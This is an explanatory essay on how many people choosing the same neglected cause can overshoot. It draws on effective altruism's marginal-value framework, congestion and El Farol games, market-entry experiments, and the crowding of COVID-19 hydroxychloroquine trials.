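# Coordination failures when many people independently choose the same neglected cause

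## How one person picks a neglected cause

People who want to do good with their careers or money are often advised to go where extra help is scarcest. This advice is meant for one additional person. If many people follow it at once, help there is no longer scarce, and some of them would have done more good elsewhere. This is a coordination failure, because each person chooses sensibly but the group achieves less than it would have if the same effort had been spread differently. The advice is common in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Much of the writing on the advice and its limits comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and helped to start the movement.

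A young biologist is choosing between research on cancer and research on tuberculosis. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people. It also gets roughly 100 times the research money, more than $80 billion a year against about $800 million, according to *Strategic Cause Selection*, in which the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) explains how it chooses causes. Cancer research therefore gets about twelve times as much money per death. Unless tuberculosis is much harder to study, the biologist will probably find more good work left undone in tuberculosis research.

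### Marginal value and diminishing returns

The biologist is comparing marginal values, meaning the good done by one more person or dollar, given what is already there. The world's cancer researchers together may well do far more good than its tuberculosis researchers, but that is irrelevant to the choice, because the biologist can add only one researcher to either group.

Marginal value, the good done by each further person or dollar, usually falls as a field grows, because people take the best opportunities first. Economists call this diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that sends treatments first to the regions with the most malaria and the least medicine. When it raises more money, it moves on to regions with less malaria, where the same money saves fewer lives. In the 2000s, by one estimate,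 wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large funders have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life.

In a hypothetical example, a large cause has 100 people working on it and a smaller one has 10. In the large cause, the next person adds 1,000 years of healthy life divided by the number of people already there, or 10 years. In the small cause, the next person adds 400 years divided by the number already there, or 40 years. The next person therefore does four times as much good in the small cause, although it is the less important of the two. This advantage shrinks as more people join the small cause. The next person adds 20 years once it has 20 people, and 10 years, the same as in the large cause, once it has 40.

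### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody knows marginal values like these directly, so people who compare causes break them into parts that are easier to guess. GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, had an early version for political causes, with importance, tractability and "crowdedness" as its criteria. Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell, built its choice of causes on the same three ideas. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* then turned them into ratios:

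- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiply the three together and the middle terms cancel. The percentage of the problem solved is below the line in the first ratio and above it in the second. The percentage increase in resources is below the line in the second and above it in the third. What remains is good done ÷ extra person or dollar, which is marginal value. The two invented causes look like this:

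| | Large cause | Small cause |
|---|---|---|
| People already at work | 100 | 10 |
| Importance: healthy years per 1% of the problem solved | 100 | 40 |
| Tractability: % of the problem solved per 1% more people | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more people per extra person | 1 | 10 |
| Product: healthy years per extra person | 10 | 40 |

The word "neglected" confuses newcomers because, under the third ratio, a cause can be neglected even with thousands of people working on it. The ratio measures how much one more person adds in proportion to the work already being done.

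The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that crowding lowers marginal value. That claim comes from giving both causes the same figure in the tractability row. If returns were constant, each person would solve the same share of either problem however many others worked on it. One per cent more people is one person in the large cause and a tenth of a person in the small one, so tractability would be ten times higher in the large cause. This would exactly cancel the large cause's tenfold disadvantage in neglectedness, so the case for choosing the cause with fewer people depends entirely on diminishing returns.

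Equal tractability means that each doubling of a field's resources produces the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, called this the law of logarithmic returns and offered it as a first approximation for fields made up of many different problems. Part of the evidence is that new drug approvals in the United States have accumulated at a roughly steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt allows that other causes may contribute. The rule fits worst at the start and end of a field. One count of leading contributors to scientific fields found the logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. If progress in a young field follows a square root, a tenfold increase in people cuts marginal value to about a third, compared with a tenth under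 the logarithmic rule. So marginal value in the most neglected fields may fall more slowly than the standard formula implies as people join, and 80,000 Hours thinks that fields of fewer than about 100 people sometimes have increasing returns.

Importance and neglectedness vary enormously between causes, but tractability probably varies less. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that calling one cause 100 times more tractable than another is a strong claim, whereas a 300-fold difference in scale is easy to find. Even so, the inputs to the resulting rankings are rough. 80,000 Hours scores causes on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of 100. By that standard, the fourfold lead in the table is too small for reasonable confidence. The choice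 also depends on the person, since someone with a gift for the large cause could easily make up a factor of four.

### Single-player reasoning

So far the biologist has treated the headcounts as fixed. 80,000 Hours uses the term "single-player approach" for choosing the best option on the assumption that everyone else's choices stay fixed. This approach often works well. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes a new donor in a field where all the other donors give out of emotional attachment. They will give the same amounts to the same places whatever the newcomer does, so the newcomer can work out what they will leave unfunded and pay for the best of it.

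Choosing a cause because it is neglected works only if the newcomer's contribution is small compared with what the field already spends. A single donor can be too large to meet this condition. Philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning when Coefficient Giving launched a fund for it in 2024, and the fund put in $42 million in its first year. Under logarithmic returns, when spending more than triples, the next dollar does less than a third as much good as it would have before. A donor that large has to account for how much its own money lowers the marginal value of giving.

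The single-player approach also depends on other people not changing their plans when the newcomer acts, but people in a group with shared aims often do. For example, if one of several like-minded donors covers a $100,000 shortfall at a charity they all admire, the others can spend their money on something else. If that donor holds back, the others will probably cover the shortfall eventually. The gift's effect therefore differs from what a simple before-and-after comparison would show. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* warned in 2016 that the single-player approach had served effective altruism well in its early days but was starting to break down in a community of thousands who adjust to one another.

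The remaining condition is that the others are not acting on the same information. This one is easier to miss because it can fail even when nobody reacts to anyone else. A thousand strangers who read the same ranking and never meet can each reasonably assume that their own choice changes nothing, yet their choices will still be correlated.

### When thousands get the same advice

80,000 Hours publishes a ranking of the world's most pressing problems that aims to show where one additional person can do the most good, given where effort already goes. "If everyone followed our advice, our list would need to be totally different," the organisation writes, adding that this will probably never happen. It thinks it can safely assume that most of the world will carry on unaffected, and promises to change its advice if that stops being true.

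The audience for career advice can be small compared with the world's workforce but large compared with the fields at the top of the list, which are there partly because few people work in them. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control (keeping advanced AI systems to the aims their makers intend) at around 1,000, and the number working on many other risks from AI in the tens. A thousand readers would double the first of those fields, and thirty would double a field of thirty. By the logarithmic rule, doubling a field halves what the next arrival adds. The better the advice is at finding neglected fields, the smaller those fields will be, and the more the same number of readers will crowd them. 80,000 Hours does not want all its readers working on the top one or two problems, because a group that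 is large compared with what a problem can absorb will run out of useful things to do there.

If 100 newcomers to the invented causes all read that the small one is four times better and join it, the last finds 109 people already there and adds fewer than 4 healthy years, compared with 10 in the large cause. This is overshoot, which happens when so many people join a cause that the last entrants would have done more good elsewhere. In this example, it begins after about thirty newcomers. The best split sends fifty to each cause, because each person who joins the large cause also slightly reduces how much good the next one can do there.

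If all the newcomers join the small cause, they add about 980 healthy years. The best split would add about 1,140, so overshoot loses about 14% of the possible gain. If they had ignored the advice and all joined the large cause, they would have added only about 700.

### What overshoot is not

Overshoot therefore differs from a cause that was never worth entering. If the small cause were a tenth as tractable, its next person would add 4 healthy years instead of 40, fewer than in the large cause from the outset, so even the first people to enter would have misjudged it. Neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a few institutes work on its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. If they are right, a newcomer who joins because so few people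 work on ageing is making a mistake unrelated to crowding. After an overshoot, the early entrants should stay and the next ones should go elsewhere, whereas everybody should leave a cause that was never worth entering.

People also mistake a job that is hard to get for a field that is full. If three hundred people apply for three posts, the field still gains only three workers, and each of them may have a high marginal value. A long queue also doesn't prove that one more application is pointless. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) points out that this depends on how ability is distributed among the applicants. If their output in the job would range evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 100 applicants will score about 99 on average and the best of 200 about 99.5, so the second hundred add very little. But if a few people are vastly better than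 the rest, so that only a quarter as many people exceed the bar each time it doubles, then doubling the number of applicants raises the expected output of the best one by about 40%. Little is lost when a rejected applicant has spent only a weekend on the form. If that applicant spent three years training for the post and has no other use for the training, the queue does suggest that too many people trained for it.

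### Why entry does not stop by itself

If the hundred newcomers arrived one at a time, checked how many people each cause already had, and joined the one where an extra person would add more, they would not overshoot. The first thirty would join the small cause. Then about five would join the large cause for every two who joined the small one, and the hundred would end up split evenly, which is the best possible split. Single-player reasoning works for a crowd as long as each person decides after the previous one has started work, looks at the true headcount, and cares only about marginal value.

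In practice, people entering a field often fail to meet one or more of these conditions. They may all decide in the same month, when each sees only ten people in the field. They may copy earlier entrants, assuming that so many people can't be wrong, without checking how much room is left. Their training may take years, and the field may have changed by the time they join it. Salaries, prestige or credit may also reward them for entering a field where one more person adds very little.

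## Many people acting on the same signal at once

Suppose two causes, A and B, are equally important, and 100 people work on A and 300 on B. A newcomer who would be equally good at either reads those headcounts and joins A. In the same month, 399 other people read them and join A too. The headcounts are a common signal, a piece of information that many people act on. Everyone chooses before they can see the others' choices, and nobody copies anyone else or gets a fact wrong.

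### Four hundred newcomers and two causes

Suppose each cause follows the logarithmic rule, so that n people working on it produce ln(n) units of good, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more person then adds about 1/n units, which is 1/100 of a unit in A and 1/300 in B. The newcomers are right that the next person does about three times as much good in A as in B.

After all 400 join, A has 500 people and B still has 300. The next person would add 1/500 of a unit in A and 1/300 in B, so B is now the better choice. The best split would have been 400 people in each cause, with 300 newcomers going to A and 100 to B.

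A quarter of the newcomers are in the wrong cause, but the loss is small. Growing A from 100 people to 500 adds ln(500) − ln(100), or about 1.61 units, which is about 96% of the roughly 1.67 units the best split would have added. The loss is small because the last hundred people still do useful work in A. Each of them adds between 1/500 and 1/400 of a unit there, compared with between 1/400 and 1/300 in B.

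If 2,000 newcomers read the same headcounts and all join A, it ends up with 2,100 people, seven times as many as B, and the crowd achieves about 79% of the possible gain. That percentage understates how many careers are wasted because, under logarithmic returns, the last thousand people add little wherever they go. About 1,190 well-placed newcomers would have done as much good as these 2,000, and the other 810 could have done something else without reducing the total.

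| Newcomers, all joining A | Share of the possible gain | Well-placed newcomers who would do as much good | Share of the possible gain if A can use only 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 200 | 86% |
| 400 | 96% | 375 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 79% | about 1,190 | 32% |

If nobody had published the headcounts and 400 newcomers had divided evenly, A would have had 300 people and B 500, which is exactly as good as the 500 and 300 that result when all of them follow the signal. Following the signal does better than an even division when there are fewer than 400 newcomers and worse when there are more, even though the headcounts are accurate in both cases. With 2,000 newcomers, an even division would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gain.

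In the last column of the table, A can no longer use everyone who joins. Newcomers often need supervisors, equipment or posts, which a field can't add quickly. A field's capacity limit is the number of newcomers it can use in a given period, whatever the size of the problem. If A can use only 150 of the 400 newcomers, the other 250 add nothing, when they could have almost doubled B. The 400 then achieve 60% of what was possible under the limit, and a crowd of 2,000 achieves 32%.

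A capacity limit therefore matters much more than the shape of the diminishing-returns curve. With no capacity limit, crowds of 400 and 2,000 would achieve 97% and 85% of the possible gain under the gentler square-root rule that may suit young fields, close to the logarithmic figures. The loss becomes serious when the crowd is very large compared with the field, or when returns stop abruptly. Even then, the figures assume that surplus newcomers stay put. If the 250 people whom A can't use notice within a few months and move to B, the group loses only those months.

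### Why taking turns works

These people, like the hundred newcomers in the previous section, would have done better by choosing one at a time with up-to-date headcounts. The theory of congestion games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal set out in 1973, explains why. In a congestion game, what a player gets from an option depends on how many people choose it. Rosenthal showed how to calculate a single number for the whole group such that, whenever one player switches, the number changes by exactly as much as that player gains or loses. In a 1996 paper, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied the wider class of games that have such a number and called them potential games.

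If players switch one at a time, and only when they gain by it, the potential rises with every switch, so no arrangement can repeat. The number of possible arrangements is finite, so the switching must eventually stop. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching alone.

The potential is the sum, across all options, of what a person in each option would get at a headcount of one, of two, and so on up to the present number. For people who share the same aims, what each person gets is their marginal contribution. The 101st person in A contributes ln(101) − ln(100) and the 102nd contributes ln(102) − ln(101), so when these are added up the middle terms cancel, leaving ln(people in A) + ln(people in B) for the two causes, which is the total good done. So when one person with accurate information moves to where they can contribute more, the total rises by the increase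 in their contribution.

With diminishing returns, a group that moves one person at a time, whenever the move raises total impact, will reach the best split between causes. If 500 people work on A and 300 on B, for example, each move to B raises the total until 100 people have moved and both causes have 400. If returns increase over some range, there can be several splits that no single move improves, and the group may stop at a poor one.

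The theory's guarantees don't apply when people move together. Suppose all 400 newcomers, now in A, see that B has become the better choice and switch on the same day. Any one of them switching alone would have helped, but together they leave 100 people in A and 700 in B, and the group's share of the possible gain falls from 96% to 51%. A then looks seven times better than B.

Relying on old information has the same effect as choosing at the same time. People who arrive on different days throughout a year will make the same choice if they all rely on last year's headcount. The count doesn't have to be fully up to date, though. If someone updates it after every hundred arrivals, the first two hundred join A, which brings both causes to 300. The next hundred can join either cause, and the last hundred will join the other, so the 400 newcomers end up in the best possible split after three updates.

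### Altruists who want different things

Taking turns leads to the best total only if everyone is trying to raise the same total. Imagine two donors with $1,000 each. One cares about human lives and values a dollar spent on malaria 1.5 times as much as a dollar spent on climate change. The other cares about wildlife and values a dollar spent on nature reserves 1.5 times as much as a dollar spent on climate change. Both want less climate change, but neither values the other's favourite cause.

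Counting a dollar of climate spending as 1, the result is worth this much to either donor:

| | The other donor funds a favourite cause | The other donor funds climate work |
|---|---|---|
| This donor funds a favourite cause | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| This donor funds climate work | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Each donor gets 500 more by funding a favourite cause, whatever the other does. So both do, and each ends up with 1,500 instead of the 2,000 they would each have had if they had agreed to fund climate work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than cooperating would. The donors are unselfish, but each free-rides by leaving the other to pay for the shared cause.

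The usual advice about neglected causes encourages coordination failures because it tells donors to judge the next dollar by their own values alone. Climate change harms the poor, the economy, wildlife and future generations, so governments and many kinds of donors already spend a lot on it. A donor looking for neglected causes will therefore usually pass it over. If donors of every kind reasoned this way, causes that many of them partly want to support would get too little money. The two-cause model has the opposite problem, because in it a group with a single aim sends too many people to one cause.

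The donors' loss depends on how much their values differ. With two donors, the bargain benefits both only if each values their favourite cause less than twice as much as the shared one. With three donors, the limit is three times. Many people who choose causes by neglectedness think their best option is at least ten times better than the popular ones. If they are right, a bargain among a few donors would leave them worse off. A bargain also needs partners who would notice the concession and return it, and the thousands of people and governments who fund climate work can't act as one partner.

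Disagreement does more damage when donors spend money on persuasion. If one donor funds a campaign to expand a programme and another funds a campaign to abolish it, the two campaigns can cancel out. The same can happen to donors who don't object to each other's projects but compete for the same supporters. These conflicts can arise even between donors who share moral values, because a lasting disagreement about facts, such as how likely some disaster is, also leads them to rank projects differently.

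### Guessing what everyone else will guess

The 400 newcomers in the two-cause model are rather naive. They see that A has room but don't consider that everyone else can see it too. More thoughtful newcomers might expect a rush to A and choose B, but if they all reason this way, A stays short of people.

W. Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) models this difficulty with the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. Each week 100 people decide, without consulting one another, whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays at home otherwise. They know only how many people came in past weeks.

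In Arthur's example, no forecast can be right if all 100 people share it. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the place is crowded, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. Past attendance doesn't show which forecast to use, because people can reasonably interpret it in many ways. Suppose 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 people came in the last five weeks. Someone who expects a repeat of last week predicts 35 and goes, while someone who has noticed a five-week cycle predicts 76 and stays at home.

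Arthur simulated this on a computer. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules and gave each of the 100 simulated people a random handful of them. Each week, every person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far, then updated the rules' scores once attendance was known. Average attendance always converged to 60. At any time, about 60% of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 people and about 40% predicted more, although the particular rules in each group kept changing.

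The balance corrects itself. If, for several weeks, 70% of people expected a crowd, only about 30 would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then have been the most accurate, so more people would use them and attendance would rise. Zambrano (2004) later analysed the same set-up mathematically and related its long-run behaviour to the equilibria in which each person goes with a certain probability.

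In Arthur's El Farol bar problem, 100 people decide each week whether to go to a bar, and each goes only if they expect fewer than 60 to turn up. Attendance stays near 60 only if their forecasts differ. Arthur points out that if every forecasting rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 would go every week. If everyone had the same set of rules, they would all see the same records and pick the same best rule, so each week either everyone or no one would go. A single trusted ranking of causes could have a similar effect on its readers, however accurate it was, because it would replace many different guesses with one.

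A bad choice is also easier to correct in the El Farol problem than in a career. Someone who goes to the bar on a bad Thursday loses one evening and can try again the next week. The simulated drinkers needed weeks of repeated choices to reach a balance, but most people choose a field only a few times in their lives.

### How well real people do it

Economists and psychologists have tested real people in market-entry games, which resemble El Farol with cash prizes. In an early version run by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in the 1980s, players heard how many people a market could hold and then decided privately whether to enter. The number who entered was so close to the announced capacity that it seemed like magic to Kahneman. He realised only later that the group was in equilibrium and that no other pattern could have lasted.

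Amnon Rapoport and colleagues turned this into a standard experiment. A computer announces a capacity, c, to 20 people who can't talk to one another. Anyone who stays out gets 1 point, and anyone who enters gets 1 + 2 × (c − the number of entrants). If the capacity is 11 and 11 people enter, everybody gets 1 point and nobody has a reason to switch, since a twelfth entrant would lower the payoff for entering to −1. If only 10 enter, they get 3 points each, but an eleventh would get 1 point, the same as staying out. So 10 and 11 entrants are both equilibria.

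Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, ran this game with three groups of 20 for 100 rounds each, changing the capacity every round. The number of entrants was about two away from equilibrium on average in the first ten rounds, 0.8 away in the next ten, and within about one after that. Players made their decisions in very different ways, but the total number of entrants followed the capacity closely. Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2000), in *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, let players enter either of two markets or neither, and again found that the totals came remarkably close to equilibrium.

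These results suggest that simultaneous choice alone isn't enough to cause a large overshoot. Even in the first ten rounds, 20 strangers with little practice missed by only about two people. Unlike the newcomers in the two-cause model, they knew how many people the market could hold, and knew that everyone else knew it too. Telling readers that a field can use 11 more people, rather than that it is the best one to enter, prompts them to consider what other readers will do.

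Seale and Olson (2001), in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, found that uncertainty about the capacity, or differences between the players, did little to disrupt the match between the number of entrants and the capacity. Players had much more trouble when the game included "legitimation", an idea from the study of organisations in which early entrants make a new market more credible and so more rewarding for later ones. Young causes may have the same problem, because the first few arrivals can make the next one more useful. A newcomer has to guess both whether enough others will come and whether too many will.

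Sundali and Seale (2004), in *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions*, let four groups of 20 signal their intentions before choosing whether to enter. When signals were free, 69% were promises to enter, and players broke 40% of those promises, apparently because some hoped to scare others away. When breaking a promise cost money, players kept 97% of their promises. Neither kind of signal brought the groups closer to equilibrium than the earlier groups had come without signals. The signals may have added little because players could already see the capacity on the screen.

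The equilibrium number of entrants can leave the group worse off than a smaller number would. With a capacity of 8, seven or eight people enter in equilibrium. The 20 players together get 34 points if seven enter and 20 if eight do, but they would get 52 if only four entered. A fifth entrant gains 6 points but reduces the payoffs of the other four by 2 points each, a net loss of 2 for the group. Players who wanted the highest total would stop at four, but these players were earning money for themselves, and they never moved towards the better outcome. The experiments are good evidence that people can predict a crowd. They are weaker evidence about whether a group of altruists would spread out well, because that also depends on whether each member cares about the total or about a personal reward.

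### Who enters and who stays out

A group can have the right number of entrants in every round even though which members enter keeps changing. This switching matters little in a game, but people who keep changing fields during their careers struggle to build expertise in any of them. In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1998), Rapoport and colleagues found large differences between individual players that did not shrink with practice. Duffy and Hopkins point out in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (2004) that groups in earlier experiments looked as if they were in equilibrium on average, but their members did not behave as any equilibrium requires.

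Duffy and Hopkins studied what it takes for players to settle into fixed roles. In their game, six people each chose whether to enter or stay out. Staying out always paid $8. Entering paid $8.20 each if two people entered and $6.20 each if three did. In the stable arrangement, two people always enter and four never do. Each group played 100 rounds with the same payoffs, but what players could see varied. Some saw only their own earnings. Others also knew the payoff rule and saw how many people had entered. A third set had all this information and also saw what each person had done.

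The players who saw only their own earnings began to settle near the end, and seeing the totals made little difference. One group that could see the totals still averaged three entrants over its last ten rounds, so those who entered usually earned less than those who stayed out. Seeing each person's choices made a large difference. One group found a stable arrangement by round 54 and kept it to the end, another kept one from round 85, and a third held one for only seven rounds. The learning theories that Duffy and Hopkins were testing predicted that this extra information would have no effect.

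The experiment had only three groups of each kind, too few to show how strong the effect is, but there is a plausible reason for it. If the same two people have entered for the last ten rounds, the others can expect them to enter again, and so stop trying to enter themselves. People who see only a headcount of two can't tell whether those two are committed or about to leave. People choosing a cause face the same problem when they know how many people work in it but not how many intend to stay.

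### When everyone expects to be above average

In all these games except some of Seale and Olson's, one entrant was as good as another. In real fields ability matters, and people often misjudge their own. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, built this into the game by ranking entrants either by chance or by their scores on a test of skill. The top entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every entrant below them lost $10. With a capacity of 4, the entrants as a group break even when nine enter, because five losses of $10 cancel the $50 prize.

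More people entered when the ranking depended on skill than when it depended on chance. The difference was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have considered how good they were but overlooked that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good. Players predicted the number of entrants fairly well, so the extra entry didn't come from failing to foresee the crowd. They entered because they expected to beat most of the other entrants.

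This kind of overshoot is hard to prevent by publishing better headcounts, because people with unusual talent for a crowded field often should join it, and many more people believe they have that talent than actually do. Career advisers may make the overshoot worse if they describe a field as full except for outstanding candidates, since the people most likely to apply are those who think they are outstanding.

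### If everyone looks for gaps

Headcounts may mislead even the first newcomer, apart from any trouble caused by the size or timing of the crowd. Diminishing returns make a cause less rewarding as more people join it, but a cause with few people may still be less rewarding than a different cause with many, because the people already working may have had good reasons for choosing as they did.

If everyone else choosing between causes shares a newcomer's values, knows the facts and goes wherever one more person would add most, they will keep joining the better causes until one more person would add the same amount in every cause that anyone works on. The number of people in one of those causes would then be no guide to the value of joining it. The most neglected causes, those with nobody in them, would be worse choices than the rest, because someone would already have joined if they were any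 good.

In less extreme cases, if returns are logarithmic, the next person to join a cause adds (p + u) / r, where p is the part of the cause's importance and tractability that the newcomer can see, u is the part they can't see, and r is the number of people already there. If other people choose without knowing anything about u, it averages out to zero, and joining a cause with a third as many people does three times as much good on average if p is the same. But if other people know something about u, they will tend to go where it is high, so a small headcount is partly a sign that a cause is worse than it looks.

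In the two-cause model, suppose the newcomer thinks B's 300 people are equally likely to be there by accident or because they know B is three times as productive as it seems. The next person in B adds 1/300 of a unit in the first case and 1/100, the same as in A, in the second. The average is 1/150, so the newcomer should consider A one and a half times as good as B, instead of three times.

People already compare causes on importance and tractability as well as neglectedness, but this lowers the ranking of a cause that experts avoid for good reason only if the newcomer knows at least as much as the people who stayed away. It also fails when people take the common shortcut of assuming that causes are about equally tractable. If well-informed people tend to avoid hopeless problems, neglected causes will on average be less tractable than popular ones, and anyone who gives them the same tractability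 score will rank them too high.

The better reply is to ask why a cause is neglected. Tuberculosis research, for example, gets far less money per death than cancer research, but most people who die of tuberculosis live in poor countries and have little influence over how rich countries spend their research money. A donor who counts every life equally can see why other people would neglect tuberculosis research even if it were very productive. The same goes for other groups that have little money and no vote, such as animals and future generations. Neglect that comes from a difference in values is not evidence that u is low, so the headcount becomes a good guide again.

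This reply justifies using the rule to compare causes that effective altruists favour with causes that the rest of the world favours, because the rest of the world mostly isn't looking for the same gaps. It gives much weaker support for using the rule to choose between two causes on the same published list. Thousands of people with similar values have read that list, and if one of its causes is still short of people, some of them may have looked into it and rejected it for a good reason.

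## Measured cases from charity and medicine

In the two-cause model, crowding did little harm until the field could not absorb more newcomers. Real fields have also reached that point, and the excess has been measured in three cases. Medical researchers rushed to test one drug against COVID-19 and used up patients whom other trials could have enrolled, and much of that loss was permanent. A malaria charity and a tsunami appeal drew excess donations, which a charity can save or sometimes spend elsewhere.

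### Too many trials of one drug

In early 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19, and hydroxychloroquine looked promising. It had done well in laboratory tests, it came as a pill, and doctors knew its side effects from its use against malaria and rheumatic disease. In March the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for emergency use, and prescriptions rose sharply. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) cites a group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York City, 59% of whom received the drug.

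Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers responded to the same signs by testing the same drug. Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues (2020), in *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, counted 683 trials of ways to treat or prevent the disease in the first 100 days, up to 9 April. Of these, 110 tested hydroxychloroquine. None tested social distancing or lockdowns, although those measures were affecting billions of people. By 8 June the main American registry alone listed 143 trials of hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*.

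Half of the 683 trials planned to enrol 118 people or fewer. A trial of that size can sometimes show that a drug speeds recovery, but it can rarely show that a drug saves lives. Suppose 23.5% of patients die with ordinary care, and a drug would prevent a fifth of those deaths. If half the patients in a trial take the drug, and the researchers use the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, their chance of detecting the benefit depends on the size of the trial:

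| Patients in the trial | Chance of detecting the benefit |
|---|---|
| 95 | 8% |
| 334 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 45% |
| 2,400 | 81% |

Janiaud and colleagues found a median planned size of 334 among the 104 hydroxychloroquine trials that planned to enrol fewer than 5,000 people. Few trials enrolled as many patients as planned. When Axfors and colleagues pooled 26 hydroxychloroquine trials, the median size was 95. One German trial was planned for 2,700 patients and contributed 16.

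Twenty-five trials of 95 patients use about as many people as one trial of 2,400, but each small trial would probably miss the benefit. So the researchers' choice of the same drug was only part of the problem. Even if they had all studied hydroxychloroquine, they could have got a quick answer by putting their patients into one trial.

Estimates of how many COVID-19 trials were useful depend on the standard used. Janet Woodcock, who led the US government's work on COVID-19 treatments, said in 2020 that the FDA expected only about 6% of trial arms (groups of patients given the same treatment) to produce data that doctors could act on. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System* reports that she blamed trials that did not assign treatments at random or had too few patients.

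Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, were less pessimistic. They studied 500 trials that started in the first half of 2020. Of the 194 they could judge on every criterion, 30% were well designed, recruited on schedule and did not repeat an earlier trial. Their standard was harsh in requiring that neither patients nor doctors know who was getting the drug. RECOVERY, the British trial that did most to settle whether hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19, would not have met that requirement.

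### How RECOVERY pooled its patients

RECOVERY tested several drugs at once, under one plan, in 175 British hospitals. Staff randomly assigned each patient to one of the drugs or to usual care alone, so a single usual-care group could serve as the comparison for every drug. The organisers made that group twice as large as each drug group. They enrolled their first patient nine days after their first meeting, and enrolled 13% of all COVID-19 patients in British hospitals during the first wave, according to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*.

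Horby and Landray (2020) announced the RECOVERY trial's hydroxychloroquine result on 5 June in *Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy*. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients on the drug had died, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 on usual care. Chance could explain the difference, but the groups were large enough to rule out any meaningful benefit. The FDA revoked its authorisation of the drug ten days after the announcement. Within the same few months, RECOVERY also showed that the steroid dexamethasone reduces deaths.

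The small trials added little to what was learned about hydroxychloroquine. RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial supplied about two thirds of the patients in the analysis by Axfors and colleagues. The pooled odds of death were 11% higher with the drug, and the larger number of patients made it unlikely that chance explained the whole difference. Pooling the results afterwards therefore recovered some value from the small trials, though much of the extra precision came from Solidarity.

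Shared trials can also fail. DisCoVeRy, a European trial, planned to enrol 3,200 patients, but by mid-June 2020 it had recruited 758 in France and only one in the rest of Europe. A second British trial, PRINCIPLE, tested hydroxychloroquine on people who were ill at home. Regulators closed that part of the trial early, and *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* reports too few hospital admissions and deaths to show whether the drug prevented them.

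### Running out of patients

The supply of patients limited COVID-19 trials. One Chinese team enrolled only 150 people, too few for a conclusive result. In *Hydroxychloroquine in patients with mainly mild to moderate coronavirus disease 2019*, the team explains that recruitment was unexpectedly hard because so many trials had started at once, after an urgent call from the national health authorities. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), a summary of a workshop held at the FDA's request, reports that, with some exceptions, patients and hospital capacity had run short by the time larger and better-designed trials were starting.

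Investigators in 19 trials told Janiaud and colleagues that falling case numbers were also making it hard to recruit patients. But Hutchinson and colleagues found that 30% of trials with a site in the United States had serious recruitment problems, compared with 18% of trials without one, and they suspect that competition for patients in a fragmented health system contributed.

Simultaneous choice explains only some of the excess. Of the 104 smaller hydroxychloroquine trials, 86 were registered after the first trial that planned to enrol more than 5,000 people. Trial registries are public, so most of the later teams could have seen that a very large trial was already planned. Some were asking a different question, such as whether the drug prevented infection. Others may have had no practical way to join a larger trial, and their patients might otherwise have taken hydroxychloroquine outside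 any study. For a single hospital in that position, a small randomised trial was a reasonable choice.

Hutchinson and colleagues found that only 4% of the trials matched an earlier trial in phase, patients, treatment, comparison group and main outcome, but 82% did when they ignored the comparison group and outcome. Some of the differences in comparison group or outcome were trivial. One team might measure the death rate and another the time until death, which made their results harder to combine and gave doctors little extra information.

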